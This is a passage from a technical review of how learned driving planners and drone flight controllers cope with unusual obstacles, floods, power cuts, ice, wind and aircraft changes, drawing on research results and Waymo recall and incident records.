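UniAD and VAD failed badly, although Ljungbergh and colleagues found from the planners' outputs that they had perceived the scene accurately. Later planners do better, but the published figures vary with the test set-up. *CriticalScenes* (2026) reports collision rates of 66.7% for UniAD and 52.7% for SparseDrive, while the closed-loop comparison that *LaWanle* cites gives 89% for UniAD. The UniAD figures may differ because testers did not all keep its hand-written final step. *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (Seyam, Wiederer and colleagues, 2026) reports 28.0% for SparseDrive and 37.5% for DiffusionDrive. Language-based models have no obvious advantage,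 since *Reasoning-VLA* (2025) reports that its best model collided in 59.4% of runs.

The average also mixes easy and hard cases. A car can avoid a stationary vehicle by braking, but it has to steer clear of an oncoming one. DiffusionDrive hit the stationary vehicle in about 7% of runs, the oncoming one in 57% and the crossing one in 50%.

Seyam and colleagues then found that in 95.9% of the collisions, DiffusionDrive had detected the vehicle it hit. This agrees with the PlanT 2.0 result that planning is the weaker part. The figure may slightly overstate how well the model perceives vehicles, because a vehicle counted as detected if the model found it in at least half of the instances within 5 to 35 metres, so a late detection could still pass. The vehicles were also ordinary cars, which the model had learned to recognise, so the result does not carry over to a chain or a fallen tree.

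Because perception was mostly working, Seyam and colleagues retrained only the planning part. They searched for manoeuvres by another vehicle that would make a particular planner crash, looked for a safe escape from each, and discarded the 15% that had none. Training on 50 such scenes, mixed with normal driving, cut SparseDrive's collision rate from 28.0% to 12.2% and DiffusionDrive's from 37.5% to 19.2%. DiffusionDrive's rate fell by only about 7 points, instead of 18, when it trained on scenes made to defeat SparseDrive. Each planner seems to have its own weaknesses, so a shared library of dangerous scenes may help less than one would expect from its size. *CriticalScenes* reported a weaker result with its own generated scenes. UniAD hit stationary vehicles less often (23.1%, down from 33.1%) but oncoming ones slightly more often, and its overall collision rate hardly changed.

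### Gates and chains on real roads

In May 2025 Waymo recalled about 1,200 robotaxis because their software could let them drive into gates, chains and similar barriers. The company knew of 16 such collisions between 2022 and 2024, all minor and without injuries. It had updated the software by the end of 2024, so the recall documented a finished repair and took no cars off the road.

Waymo's extra sensors and detailed maps should help its cars find a barrier across a driveway more easily than a camera-only car could. But a chain is so thin that it covers few pixels and returns few laser points, and the road beyond it looks open, like the road pictured on Fail2Drive's wall. It is unclear from the recall whether the cars missed the barriers or detected them and judged them passable.

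Waymo's collisions with barriers show that a commercial fleet with several kinds of sensor and years of road experience can respond wrongly to an ordinary physical object. They are not direct evidence against end-to-end learning, because the software involved was probably more modular than the system Waymo described in late 2025.

### Does more varied training data solve the problem?

Developers of commercial systems reasonably object to the simulator results because CARLA has few objects and situations, so a network trained there can score well by memorising them. A fleet on real roads encounters thousands of kinds of roadworks, loose loads and badly parked vehicles. Gerstenecker and colleagues limit their claims to simulation.

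The photorealistic tests do not fully answer the objection, because their planners learned from little data. nuScenes contains 1,000 recordings of about 20 seconds each, or roughly five and a half hours. Seyam and colleagues cite an estimate that safety-critical situations take up less than 0.03% of real driving time. At that rate, nuScenes would contain at most six seconds of them, while a million hours of fleet recordings could contain up to 300 hours.

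More varied training data can also help a driver in situations the data does not contain. SimLingo often kept its speed on Fail2Drive's fully blocked roads and hit the blocking vehicle. After Zhong and colleagues retrained it on corrections to its own mistakes, it slowed down and stopped, although its training included no blocked roads of that kind. They suspect that the examples recorded just before each correction taught it to slow down more generally when something is in the way.

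Still, more data does not by itself remove shortcuts, as Codevilla and colleagues found. Real roadworks nearly always have signs and cones, so a network that copies real drivers could learn to look for the cones, as PlanT 2.0 did. Broad pretraining is no guarantee either. SimLingo is built on a vision-language model pretrained on a wide range of images, yet its performance dropped more on the new routes than that of TransFuser++.

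The objection therefore casts more doubt on the size of the reported drops than on the explanation for them. A commercial system would very probably do better than the models in Fail2Drive on hay bales and animals, which turn up on real roads. How much better is unknown, because neither Tesla nor Waymo has published a test that runs its driving model on the same road twice, once with a familiar obstacle and once with one its developers kept out of the training data.

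## How do driverless fleets cope with floods, ice and power cuts?

When Tesla's FSD fails in glare, the supervising driver may be able to take over, but a Waymo robotaxi has nobody at the wheel. If the street ahead is flooded or the traffic lights lose power, the car must handle the situation itself, wait for advice from remote staff, or stay where it is until someone collects it.

Waymo's driving software surrounds a learned model with maps and a checking layer, so it is not a single end-to-end network. Its failures, which federal and state filings describe in some detail, show how a learned driver with more safeguards than most behaves in conditions its developers had not prepared it for, but they do not indicate how often a pure camera-to-steering network would fail in a flood.

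### The car that drove into a flood

On 20 April 2026, during heavy rain in San Antonio, Texas, floodwater swept an empty Waymo car into Salado Creek. Nobody was hurt, according to Texas Public Radio's *Waymo recalls almost 3,800 robotaxis after flooding incident in San Antonio* (2026).

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), filed with NHTSA, describes how a Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph (64 km/h) limit. The car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and kept going. Four days later, Waymo's safety board decided to recall 3,791 vehicles running the fifth or sixth generation of its driving system. Waymo estimated that all of them had the defect, which was that on faster roads a car "may slow but not stop" for such water.

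The software responded wrongly to the flood. Muddy water hides the road surface, so better sensors might have improved the depth estimate. But the software had already classed the water as possibly impassable, which was enough reason to stop, because a driver who doesn't know how deep a flood is should not enter it.

Slowing down is the right response to a puddle, where the main dangers are spray and loss of tyre contact at speed, but it does little in deep water, where a car can float at any speed. An electric car that weighs 2,200 kg and has an underside of 8 square metres floats once the water rises 2,200 / (1,000 × 8) ≈ 0.28 metres above the underside, assuming that none leaks in. With typical ground clearance, the water is then about 0.45 metres deep. When the water is only 0.14 metres above the underside, the tyres press on the road with half the car's weight, so they have half their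 usual grip against a sideways current.

Waymo left the cause field on the form blank. The Next Web blames the lack of a hard-stop condition for water in the decision software, which fits Waymo's description but goes further than it. In the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* (2026), a Waymo spokesperson said the problem was specific to faster roads, without explaining why. One possibility is that the software's response was a compromise between the risk from the water and the risk of being hit from behind after stopping in a fast lane.

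An end-to-end network could easily make the same mistake. PlanT 2.0 received the exact position of every obstacle in simulation and still did badly at blocked roads. Waymo's engineers could at least tell that the car had detected the water, because their system outputs detections separately from the path. A network like DAVE-2 outputs only a steering value, so its developers would not know whether it had detected the water. It is unclear from the recall form whether the learned model, a hand-written rule or the checking layer let the car continue, so the case is not evidence against learned planning in particular.

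### Keeping the cars away from water

On the day of the accident, Waymo introduced an interim remedy, using weather controls and map changes to keep its fleet away from faster roads at times of high flood risk. Any company that owns its whole fleet can do this within hours, whatever kind of network drives the cars, but the method depends on knowing in advance where the water will be.

A month later, on 20 May, more than 2 inches (5 centimetres) of rain fell on Atlanta during the rush hour. An empty Waymo car entered a flooded road and stood there for about an hour before the company recovered it, Quartz (2026) reported. Waymo said that roads were flooding before the National Weather Service had issued any flash flood alert, one of the signals the company uses to prepare its fleet. Waymo told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) that one car needed recovery and "a handful" of others were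 "temporarily waylaid". The company suspended service in six cities, in some of them as a precaution, according to Semafor's *Waymo suspends services in six US cities after flooding* (2026).

The final remedy was still in development when Waymo filed the recall. NHTSA's reply, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), required an amended report describing the remedy. Six months later, the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026) mentioned only the tighter weather limits and Waymo's statement that it was working on further software safeguards.

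On 18 November 2026 flooding stranded Waymo cars in San Francisco. Downtown received 58.7 millimetres of rain, the most for that date since 1918, according to Infobae's *Una tormenta histórica inundó San Francisco y dejó robotaxis de Waymo varados* (2026). Waymo had followed the storm for hours and reduced the number of cars on the road, but it suspended service only after 11 a.m. *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street* (Barmann, 2026) reports that by then one car had stopped in front of water spouting from manhole covers and was blocking one of the few passable lanes. The mayor, Daniel Lurie, counted at least five stranded cars. One passenger sat at a flooded junction for half an hour before remote staff moved the car to the right-hand lane. Service resumed the next day.

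The San Antonio car should have stopped short of the deep water. The Oak Street car stopped where it blocked other drivers, and it did not find a way out. A person would probably have turned round or pulled into a side street. A learned planner needs examples of those manoeuvres as much as examples of stopping, but they are rare in ordinary driving data. Some of the remaining cars may have stopped because water disabled them.

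Waymo suspended service before the next storm arrived, as it had done in Dallas and Houston in May. After talks with the mayor, it parked its Bay Area cars at 4 a.m. on 23 November because of forecast rain and very high tides. It also parked its Los Angeles cars in the storm of 1 December. Some services with human drivers stopped too. DoorDash suspended deliveries in parts of Los Angeles, according to the Los Angeles Times' *As storm pounds L.A., businesses scramble to adapt* (2026), while Uber kept running and offered free rides to emergency shelters. Parking the fleet is a sound way to prevent crashes, but it also removes transport when some people need to leave their homes.

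### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and then take turns. Sometimes the software also sends remote staff a request to confirm that the car may go, and the car waits for the answer. Waymo reports in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. It also acknowledges that a spike in requests caused a backlog, and that slow answers added to the congestion. Fortune (2025) describes videos of cars halting abruptly with hazard lights blinking, some in the middle of junctions.

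Waymo (2026) gave a fuller account to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi passenger services. Some lights had failed by noon, but the cars had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 p.m. the number of requests rose far above normal, and at 5:55 p.m. Waymo suspended service. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. After more than 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself. Waymo notes that the total includes delays caused by ordinary traffic and other drivers, so there were fewer long stops at dark lights. SFCTA, the county transportation authority, reports at least 63 cases in which someone had to retrieve a car. It also states that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but it appears to have counted stops as cars.

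*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 separate incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Most reports came between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended service. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent a total of 2 hours and 36 minutes on the line, mostly on hold. One stopped Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and another held up a public transport vehicle for 41 minutes.

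The backlog does not explain every case. At about 2:20 p.m., well before the surge in requests, firefighters arriving at the burning substation had to move a Waymo that was blocking traffic. SFMTA believes its count is low because staff put emergencies ahead of record-keeping, but it concedes that it can't fully separate the effect of the stalled cars from that of the power cut.

### How a cautious stop becomes a traffic jam

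For one car at one dark junction, waiting for a second opinion is reasonable, and the answer normally comes quickly. The delay grows once the cars send more questions than the staff can answer. When every member of staff is busy, the average wait is

$$W=\frac{N}{X}-D$$

where *N* is the number of cars, *X* the number of questions that staff can answer per minute, and *D* the number of minutes a car drives between questions. Suppose 20 people each take 30 seconds per question, so that *X* = 40. On a normal day, 800 cars that each ask once every 100 minutes send about eight questions a minute, and nearly all get an immediate answer. If dark lights make each car ask after every 10 minutes of driving, the wait becomes 800/40 − 10 = 10 minutes, and at any moment about 400 cars are standing still.

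Doubling the fleet to 1,600 cars with the same staff would triple the wait to 30 minutes. These figures are made up, and Waymo declined to tell city supervisors how many remote staff it has per car. But they show why SFMTA wants operators to prepare emergency plans that scale with fleet size.

Stationary cars make the queue worse by blocking the cars behind them, including others from the same fleet, and by slowing the crews sent to collect them. According to SFCTA's account of a March 2026 hearing, Waymo said that the surge in requests had also delayed answers on its hotline for emergency crews.

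Human drivers react differently to a traffic light that has lost power, so a few timid ones rarely stop a whole city. Cars running the same software tend to hesitate at the same kind of junction at the same time. This hesitation could count as safe in a closed-loop test with a single car. Semafor describes a similar event in China, where at least a hundred Baidu robotaxis stopped abruptly in traffic. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith argues that the San Francisco jams show why the SAE standard needs a minimum requirement for the "minimal risk condition", the state a driverless car must reach when it cannot continue its trip.

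Waymo has since added an alert to warn staff when questions about dark traffic lights surge, and a way to mark a whole region as blacked out. Waymo's Chinmay Jain told the hearing that cars in a marked region no longer need to ask before crossing (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). This should shorten the queue, but it removes a human check at junctions with no working lights. The 7,000 crossings are some evidence that the cars can manage, but Waymo has not separated the crossings a person confirmed from those the car made alone. The fix is also hard to apply to floods, because water can close one street and leave the next one dry.

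Waymo told the commission that the event raised no safety or reliability issue that needed new rules. SFMTA disagreed and asked for data on how long each stop lasted and where it happened. The request is reasonable because a two-minute stop and a forty-minute stop both count as successes in the 96% figure.

The stalls are little evidence of how end-to-end networks would behave, because they came from confirmation checks that Waymo had introduced early in its deployment and that grew too numerous for its staff to answer. A network without such a check would have crossed each dark junction based on its training, which might have kept traffic moving or caused crashes. A fleet of end-to-end cars would still risk making the same mistake everywhere at once, because every car would run the same network.

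### Braking on ice

To stop a car, friction must absorb all its energy of motion, which is why the braking distance *d* depends on the friction coefficient μ:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}mv^2=\mu m g d \quad\Rightarrow\quad d=\frac{v^2}{2\mu g}$$

The mass *m* cancels, so a heavier car needs the same distance to stop. The tyres can slow the car by at most μ*g*, which is about 6.9 m/s² on dry tarmac and just under 1 m/s² on ice, so braking distances are about seven times as long on ice. These figures exclude the distance the car travels before the brakes take hold.

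| Speed | Dry tarmac (μ = 0.7) | Ice (μ = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 5 m | 35 m |
| 50 km/h | 14 m | 98 m |
| 100 km/h | 56 m | 393 m |

The difference is larger downhill. On a 5% slope, gravity cancels half of the grip available on ice, and the stopping distance from 50 km/h doubles to nearly 200 metres. On ice, a car cannot stop at all on slopes steeper than about 10%. Ice also lowers the highest speed through a bend of radius *r*, which is √(μ*gr*). For a 50-metre radius, this is about 67 km/h on dry tarmac and 25 km/h on ice. A car that brakes in the bend has less grip left for turning.

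### Why a planned path may ignore the grip

Most driving networks output a path that requires a certain amount of braking. Stopping from 50 km/h within 30 metres, for example, requires braking at 3.2 m/s², which is less than half of what dry tarmac allows but more than three times what ice allows. The software that follows the path can press the brakes harder, and anti-lock brakes can keep the wheels turning so that the car still steers, but neither creates grip. Replanning ten times a second does not help either, because the tyres are already at their limit by the time the network detects that the car is going too fast.

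The network could plan a gentler stop if it could tell how slippery the road was. Cameras give it some clues. Human drivers slow down on roads white with snow or frost, so a network that copies them may do the same. But black ice looks much like a wet road, and lidar and radar measure where things are, not how well tyres grip.

The car's recent motion is also a weak clue to how slippery the road is. A car that slows at 0.5 m/s² moves almost the same way on ice as on dry tarmac, because it is using less grip than either surface offers. The difference becomes obvious only when a manoeuvre needs more grip than the ice provides. Comparing wheel speeds can reveal small slips earlier, but a network that receives only video, a route and the car's past motion does not get that data.

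Tests on public streets can miss this problem. The retrained steering network of Lambertenghi and colleagues completed all its runs on a wet road, but it drove at 20 km/h. At that speed, even a tight bend with a 20-metre radius requires only about 1.5 m/s² of sideways acceleration, well within the grip of wet tarmac. The test showed that the network could handle the appearance of a wet road, including its reflections, but it put almost no strain on the tyres. Gao and colleagues came closer to the problem when they observed spins in simulation, though not on ice.

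A modular system may also lack an estimate of the road's grip, but engineers can give its planner an explicit friction value and lower it for the whole fleet when the temperature drops. An end-to-end network can use that value only if it was trained with it as an input. Otherwise, it needs a separate rule that caps its speed.

### Winter service in 2026

Waymo opened its service in Denver in September 2026. According to the Los Angeles Times, it was still testing its cars in snow and other winter conditions in late November, and had built its new Ojai taxis to perform better in adverse conditions. Neither statement includes a braking distance, a minimum level of grip or a temperature at which the cars stop running. Tesla's claim about whiteouts, which NHTSA has questioned, concerns a car with a supervising driver.

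If Waymo treats snow as it treated the November rain, it will probably park its Denver cars when a storm approaches. That should work better than it did for Atlanta's flash flood, because forecasters usually predict snowstorms many hours ahead. It will help less with black ice, which can form on a single bridge on a clear night while the city's other roads stay dry.

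## Can learned flight controllers cope with wind and a changed aircraft?

A car can usually brake and stay stopped if its driving software fails, but a quadrotor (a drone with four rotors) needs a working controller even for an emergency landing. If its motors cut out at a height of 10 metres, it hits the ground in about 1.4 seconds, and if they keep running without constant corrections, it tips over.

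Most learned controllers flown in wind are state-based, so they receive no images. Wind, extra weight and damage change how an aircraft responds to motor commands, much as ice changes how a car responds to braking.

### How wind uses up thrust

A quadrotor's rotors all push along the aircraft's own vertical axis, so it can push sideways only by tilting. Ignoring the drag from its own motion, the force balance is

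$$m\mathbf{a}=T\mathbf{n}-mg\,\mathbf{e}_3+\mathbf{F}_d$$

Here *m* is the drone's mass, **a** its acceleration, *T* the total thrust, **n** the direction in which the rotors push, **e**₃ the upward direction and **F**_d the disturbance force from the wind. To hover in a steady sidewind, the vertical part of the thrust must equal the weight and the horizontal part must cancel the wind:

$$T=\sqrt{(mg)^2+F_d^2}$$

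A drone whose motors can lift at most *k* times its weight can hold its position in a sideways wind only while the wind's push stays below √(*k*² − 1) times that weight. Dao, Nguyen and Le (2026), in *How Tuning, Reference Preview, Actuator Modeling, and Fallback Policies Change Quadrotor Controller Comparisons*, simulated a 468-gram quadrotor with *k* = 2.60, which can therefore resist a sideways push of up to 2.4 times its weight. Their weakened version of it, with *k* = 1.097, can resist only 0.45 times its weight, and a downward push of a tenth of its weight makes it sink whatever the controller does.

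Real limits are lower because a quadrotor tilts by running some rotors faster than others. A controller that uses nearly all the thrust to resist the wind leaves the rotors too little room to speed up, so it can no longer steer properly. The weakened drone's rotors run at 95% of top speed even when it hovers in still air.

Wind affects light drones most. In simulations for *Statistical Turbulence and High-Fidelity Disturbance Fields for Quadrotor Flight Control*, Huang (2026) found that an 8 m/s wind accelerates a 27-gram drone at about 8 m/s² but an 830-gram racing drone at only 0.5 m/s². To stay in place, the small drone must tilt by about 39 degrees and produce 1.3 times its weight in thrust, while the racing drone must tilt by 3 degrees.

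### Training in random winds

Domain randomisation means varying the simulator's physics or images during training so that the controller can cope with differences between the simulator and the real world. Huang used it to train networks that set the speed of each motor 30 times a second. Each simulated flight had a new, randomly drawn wind, which the network never received as an input. Reinforcement learning adjusted the network's weights to keep the drone near a target on average across these flights.

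Huang trained separate networks in still air and in four kinds of wind, from simple gusts to a detailed simulation of airflow near the ground, and tested each network in all five conditions. On the racing drone, the realism of the training wind made little difference. All the networks crashed in 0 to 14% of flights and strayed about 0.3 metres from the target. Even the network trained in still air crashed in only 10% of flights in the most realistic 8 m/s wind.

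Huang concludes that training on simple gusts ranked first in every test, but the published crash rates do not support this. A network trained on turbulence with added vortices had no crashes in three of the windy tests, where the gust-trained network crashed once in 50 flights. These differences are too small to rank the networks. On the 27-gram drone in 8 m/s turbulence, the network trained in still air had the lowest crash rate, 36%, and the one trained with vortices had the highest, 58%.

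A network with no memory responds the same way to the same readings, whatever aircraft or wind produced them. In *RAPTOR*, Eschmann, Albani and Loianno (2025) argue that this makes controllers trained with domain randomisation conservative. If some of the training aircraft are too weak for a bold manoeuvre, the network learns to avoid it on the strong ones too.

In *Leveling the Playing Field*, Kunapuli, Welde and colleagues (2025) varied the aircraft instead of the wind during training, with a similarly modest benefit. They varied a simulated quadrotor's mass, resistance to rotation and thrust-to-weight ratio by up to 20%, which lowered the networks' average error in following a curved path from 0.124 to 0.119 metres. Variations of up to 40% lowered it to 0.113 metres.

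The network did far worse when its training simulator oversimplified the motors. Kunapuli and colleagues trained one network with motors that responded instantly and without limits, then tested it with realistic motors. Its average error was 0.86 metres, compared with 0.16 for a network trained with realistic motors. They ran the same test on a geometric controller, a classical design that calculates the force needed to correct an error and tilts the drone to produce it. Its error was 0.23 metres when tuned on the simplified motors and 0.18 when tuned on the realistic ones.

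### Adapting from recent history

A controller can also estimate in flight how its aircraft responds to commands. If it commands 12 newtons of thrust, a 1-kilogram drone accelerates upwards at about 2.2 m/s², while a 1.2-kilogram drone barely accelerates. A short record of commands and motion therefore contains information about the aircraft's response that a network without memory lacks.

RAPTOR uses this record to fly many different quadrotors with one network. Eschmann and colleagues first generated 1,000 simulated quadrotors with different masses, sizes, motor delays and thrust curves, then used reinforcement learning to train a separate "teacher" network for each. The teachers received information that most real drones cannot measure, including the true motor speeds and the outside force on the aircraft.

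They then trained a single student to copy all the teachers. The student flew each simulated aircraft, and the matching teacher supplied the right motor commands for the situations that came up. This resembles DAgger, except that Eschmann and colleagues discarded each round's flights instead of adding them to a collection. The student received no description of the aircraft, so it could match the teachers well only if its memory, 16 numbers updated at every step, reflected how the aircraft responded. To check this, they fitted a linear formula that estimated the thrust-to-weight ratio from the memory with an *R*² of 0.95 (1 would be a perfect fit).

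The finished network flew ten real quadrotors, weighing from 32 grams to 2.4 kilograms, without retraining. It has only 2,084 parameters and uses less than a tenth of the available computing power, even on the drone with the weakest processor. On a figure-eight course with a 5.5-second lap, its average error was 0.20 metres. On the Crazyflie, a palm-sized research drone, its error was 0.19 metres, only slightly more than the 0.17 metres of a network trained specifically for that aircraft.

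Eschmann and colleagues also flew RAPTOR outdoors in a wind of about 7 m/s with gusts up to 10 m/s, and saw no sign of instability. The drone reached more than 15 m/s relative to the air. This is rare evidence from strong natural wind, but they do not report the number of flights or the tracking error, or compare RAPTOR with another controller in these conditions.

RAPTOR also worked beyond its training range, but less accurately. Its training aircraft had thrust-to-weight ratios of up to 5. In another simulator, it kept control of a drone with a ratio of about 12 but made large height errors, which disappeared when Eschmann and colleagues limited the drone's thrust to a ratio of 5. Some real drones bobbed up and down, which Eschmann and colleagues reproduced by delaying the velocity readings by 10 to 30 milliseconds. They concluded that the network relies too heavily on these readings. This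 reliance could matter more outdoors, where satellite positioning drifts.

### Learning the force of the wind

Neural-Fly limits the learned part to estimating a force and leaves the rest to a classical controller. O'Connell, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Neural-Fly Enables Rapid Learning for Agile Flight in Strong Winds*, built it in four steps:

1. They flew a 2.6-kilogram quadrotor for two minutes in each of six steady winds, from 0 to 6.1 m/s. At each moment they calculated the force that gravity and the expected thrust did not explain.
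2. They trained a network φ to turn the drone's speed, tilt and motor commands into a set of basic force patterns. A second network tried to identify the wind from these patterns, and training penalised φ when it succeeded. This pushed φ to learn only what all the winds had in common.
3. In flight, a fast update rule adjusts a short list of coefficients *â*, which describe the current wind. It uses both the drone's position error and the error in the predicted force.
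4. The controller calculates the estimated wind force, φ*â*, and commands extra thrust and tilt to cancel it.

The update changes only the coefficients, so a credit-card-sized computer can run it during flight. O'Connell and colleagues also proved that the tracking error shrinks quickly towards a bounded range, which is harder to prove for a network that commands the motors directly.

They then flew figure-eights in a wind tunnel with 1,296 fans. The table gives the average position error in centimetres over six laps. The standard controller corrects for wind by slowly accumulating past errors. L1 adaptive control and incremental nonlinear dynamic inversion (INDI) instead estimate the unexplained force directly, without a learned model.

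| Wind | Standard | L1 | INDI | Neural-Fly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.8 | 4.2 | 6.3 | 2.9 |
| 4.2 m/s | 9.9 | 5.2 | 5.9 | 3.7 |
| 8.5 m/s | 14.7 | 11.1 | 8.2 | 5.3 |
| 12.1 m/s | 21.6 | 21.3 | 10.1 | 8.7 |
| Varying, 6.1 to 10.9 m/s | 28.2 | 11.6 | 10.3 | 6.9 |

Neural-Fly was the most accurate even at 12.1 m/s, twice the fastest wind in its training. Its error was 35% lower than INDI's at 8.5 m/s but only 14% lower at 12.1 m/s, so the learned model helped less as the wind moved further from the training data. A version with the same update rule but no learned patterns had an error of 11.2 centimetres at 12.1 m/s, slightly higher than INDI's.

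### Wind among gates and obstacles

Even a small drift can cause a collision near obstacles, so GustPilot and WAND combine a learned planner, which chooses where to fly, with classical control.

In *GustPilot*, Habel, Khan and colleagues (2026) trained a planner by reinforcement learning to fly through a single gate past a single simulated fan. It outputs a target velocity, and an INDI controller turns that into motor commands. The INDI rule for thrust is simple:

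$$\text{new thrust}=\text{last thrust}+(\text{wanted acceleration}-\text{measured acceleration})$$

Thrust here means force divided by mass, with a direction. If a gust pushes the drone left at 2 m/s² when the planner commands straight flight, the controller adds 2 m/s² of thrust to the right. It does this without a model of the wind, so GustPilot's resistance to gusts comes mostly from classical control.

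Habel and colleagues flew a 50-gram Crazyflie drone through four courses with up to six gates and four fans, ten times per course with each of two controllers. The score for each controller averages three rates: completed flights, gates passed and gates passed without contact. GustPilot, which uses INDI, scored 94.6% on average. The version with the drone's default PID controller, which reacts to the position or velocity error, its accumulated total and its rate of change, scored about 36%. GustPilot completed at least nine out of ten flights on every course, while the PID version completed 15 out of 40 overall.

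The experiment compares two classical controllers, each following the output of a similar learned planner, so it cannot show how much the learning contributed. The fans could produce wind of up to 7 m/s, but the strongest wind Habel and colleagues report for the flights was 3.5 m/s. The drone got its position from an indoor motion-capture system, and the planner ran on a separate computer.

WAND adds a learned estimate of the wind's effect to both the planning and the control. Tang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *WAND*, start from the force balance. Dividing it by the mass and rearranging gives the acceleration caused by the wind:

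$$\mathbf{a}_d=\mathbf{a}+g\,\mathbf{e}_3-\frac{T}{m}\mathbf{n}$$

Calculating **a**_d directly from noisy sensors gives poor results, so WAND estimates it with a network that uses the last ten readings of thrust command, tilt, acceleration and velocity, covering a third of a second. The planner receives this estimate along with lidar distances and the direction of the goal, and outputs a desired acceleration. The software then subtracts the wind's estimated effect. If the planner outputs 1 m/s² forwards and the wind is pushing the drone backwards at 2 m/s², the software commands 3 m/s² forwards.

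Tang and colleagues also trained the planner to leave more room on the side the wind is pushing the aircraft towards. The planner lost reward when clearance on that side fell below 0.5 metres plus 0.3 metres for every 1 m/s² of estimated disturbance, which comes to 2 metres for a disturbance of 5 m/s².

In 12 simulated wind settings, with 50 trials per method in each, WAND's success rate averaged 8.3 percentage points higher than that of a version that compensated for the wind but did not plan around it. In a fixed layout with a 7.5 m/s crosswind, WAND reached the goal in all 40 trials, while that version succeeded in 60% of trials with the wind from one side and in none with the wind from the other.

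In indoor tests with fans producing wind of up to about 7.2 m/s, WAND completed 18 of 20 flights. The simpler version completed 13, the learned planner NavRL 11 and the classical planner EGO-Planner 10. If WAND and the simpler version were equally good, a gap of five or more flights would still occur by chance about one time in eight, so the real flights alone are weak evidence that the wind-aware planning helps. Tang and colleagues also adjusted the estimator using ten minutes of real flight data, apparently from the same two indoor scenes.

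A wind estimate seems to help a learned controller more as the wind gets stronger. In *Wind-Aware Reinforcement Learning Control of a Small Quadrotor*, Tasim and Sun (2026) gave a learned controller an estimate of the wind based on the drone's own motion. In simulated winds of 4 to 12 m/s, this controller followed its path with 48% less error than a simple classical controller with no information about the wind. The wind estimate accounted for little of this gain in light wind and about half of it in strong wind.

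### Extra weight, odd propellers and lost rotors

Eschmann and colleagues loaded a RAPTOR-controlled drone with 1.2 kilograms of water bottles, doubling its weight to 2.4 kilograms and halving its thrust-to-weight ratio. Counting the battery, the load slightly exceeded the drone's specified payload. The drone could still hover, and with half the added weight it could also follow a path. When they rested a tool on top of another drone in flight, the network adjusted and the drone returned to the right height.

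They also replaced one, two and then three of a drone's two-blade propellers with random three-blade ones. RAPTOR kept the drone under control each time, although all its simulated training aircraft had four identical propellers. O'Connell and colleagues trained Neural-Fly's force patterns on a 1.4-kilogram drone and used them on the 2.6-kilogram one. At 12.1 m/s, the error rose only from 8.7 to 9.4 centimetres.

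Losing a rotor is a much bigger change. In a standard quadrotor, opposite rotors spin in the same direction and neighbouring rotors in opposite directions, so their twisting effects on the body cancel. If one rotor stops, the simplest way to avoid tipping is to slow the opposite one almost to a stop. Two rotors then carry the whole weight, and since both spin in the same direction, the body starts to spin. A drone that could lift 2.6 times its weight can now lift about 1.3 times its weight. One that could originally lift less than twice its weight, such as the Crazyflie at about 1.75 times, cannot stay up this way.

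The most convincing real flights after a rotor failure used a model-based controller rather than a learned one. *Rotor-Failure-Aware Quadrotors Flight in Unknown Environments* (2025) describes a system that detects the failure, replans the route and chooses commands by optimising over a physical model of the drone. The aircraft carries four plates that counteract torque, and a lidar that senses its surroundings while it spins fast. It flew through cluttered rooms and unfamiliar forests with a failed rotor.

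There is less evidence that learned controllers can cope with faults. *Fault Tolerant Control of a Quadcopter using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proposes a learned policy to stabilise a drone after a propeller fails in flight, and notes that little research covers this problem. *Learning-Oriented Fault-Tolerant Control for UAVs with Time-Varying Fault Estimation* (2026) estimates how badly a motor or sensor has deteriorated and uses the estimate to correct a learned controller. Its tests were numerical simulations of constant or slowly changing faults, whereas a snapped propeller removes thrust at once. The paper leaves rapidly changing faults to future work. RAPTOR's training did not cover sudden changes either, because each simulated aircraft kept the same properties for the whole flight.

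### Do they beat well-tuned classical controllers?

Many published comparisons favour the learned controller because researchers put less effort into the classical one. Kunapuli and colleagues found that researchers often tuned the classical controller by hand for hovering, then tested it on fast paths without giving it the upcoming waypoints. Kunapuli's team gave a learned controller and a classical geometric controller the same objective, practice paths and information about the path ahead. Over 1,000 simulated flights, the learned controller's average error was 0.119 metres and the geometric controller's was 0.158 metres.

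The learned controller recovered faster from a large initial error but kept a small permanent offset, while the geometric controller was slower but eventually reached the exact path. The averages don't show this difference. When a drone had about 1.1 seconds to catch a thrown ball, the learned controller caught every ball and the geometric controller caught 37%. With two seconds, both caught nearly all of them. Learned control may therefore help most after a sudden knock, and classical control when the wind is steady.

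Huang's hovering tests favoured classical control more clearly. A geometric controller, tuned once in still air, never crashed the racing drone and had an error of 0.14 to 0.16 metres in wind, about half that of the learned networks. A PID controller with settings from the 27-gram drone crashed the racer in every windy test, so comparing the networks only with that controller would have made learning look far superior. On the 27-gram drone in 8 m/s turbulence, the geometric controller crashed in 0 to 10% of flights, while the learned networks crashed in 36 to 58%. At 12 m/s, every controller failed on that drone.

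Tuning also changes the ranking among classical controllers. When Dao and colleagues gave four of them the same tuning effort, one moved from last place to first, though its lead partly depended on a wider search range for one setting. They also found that calculation delays can cause controllers that solve an optimisation problem at every step to fail. In simulation, all four versions failed with the delays measured on a small onboard computer, and limiting the number of calculation steps fixed this. A network as small as RAPTOR's avoids most of this delay.

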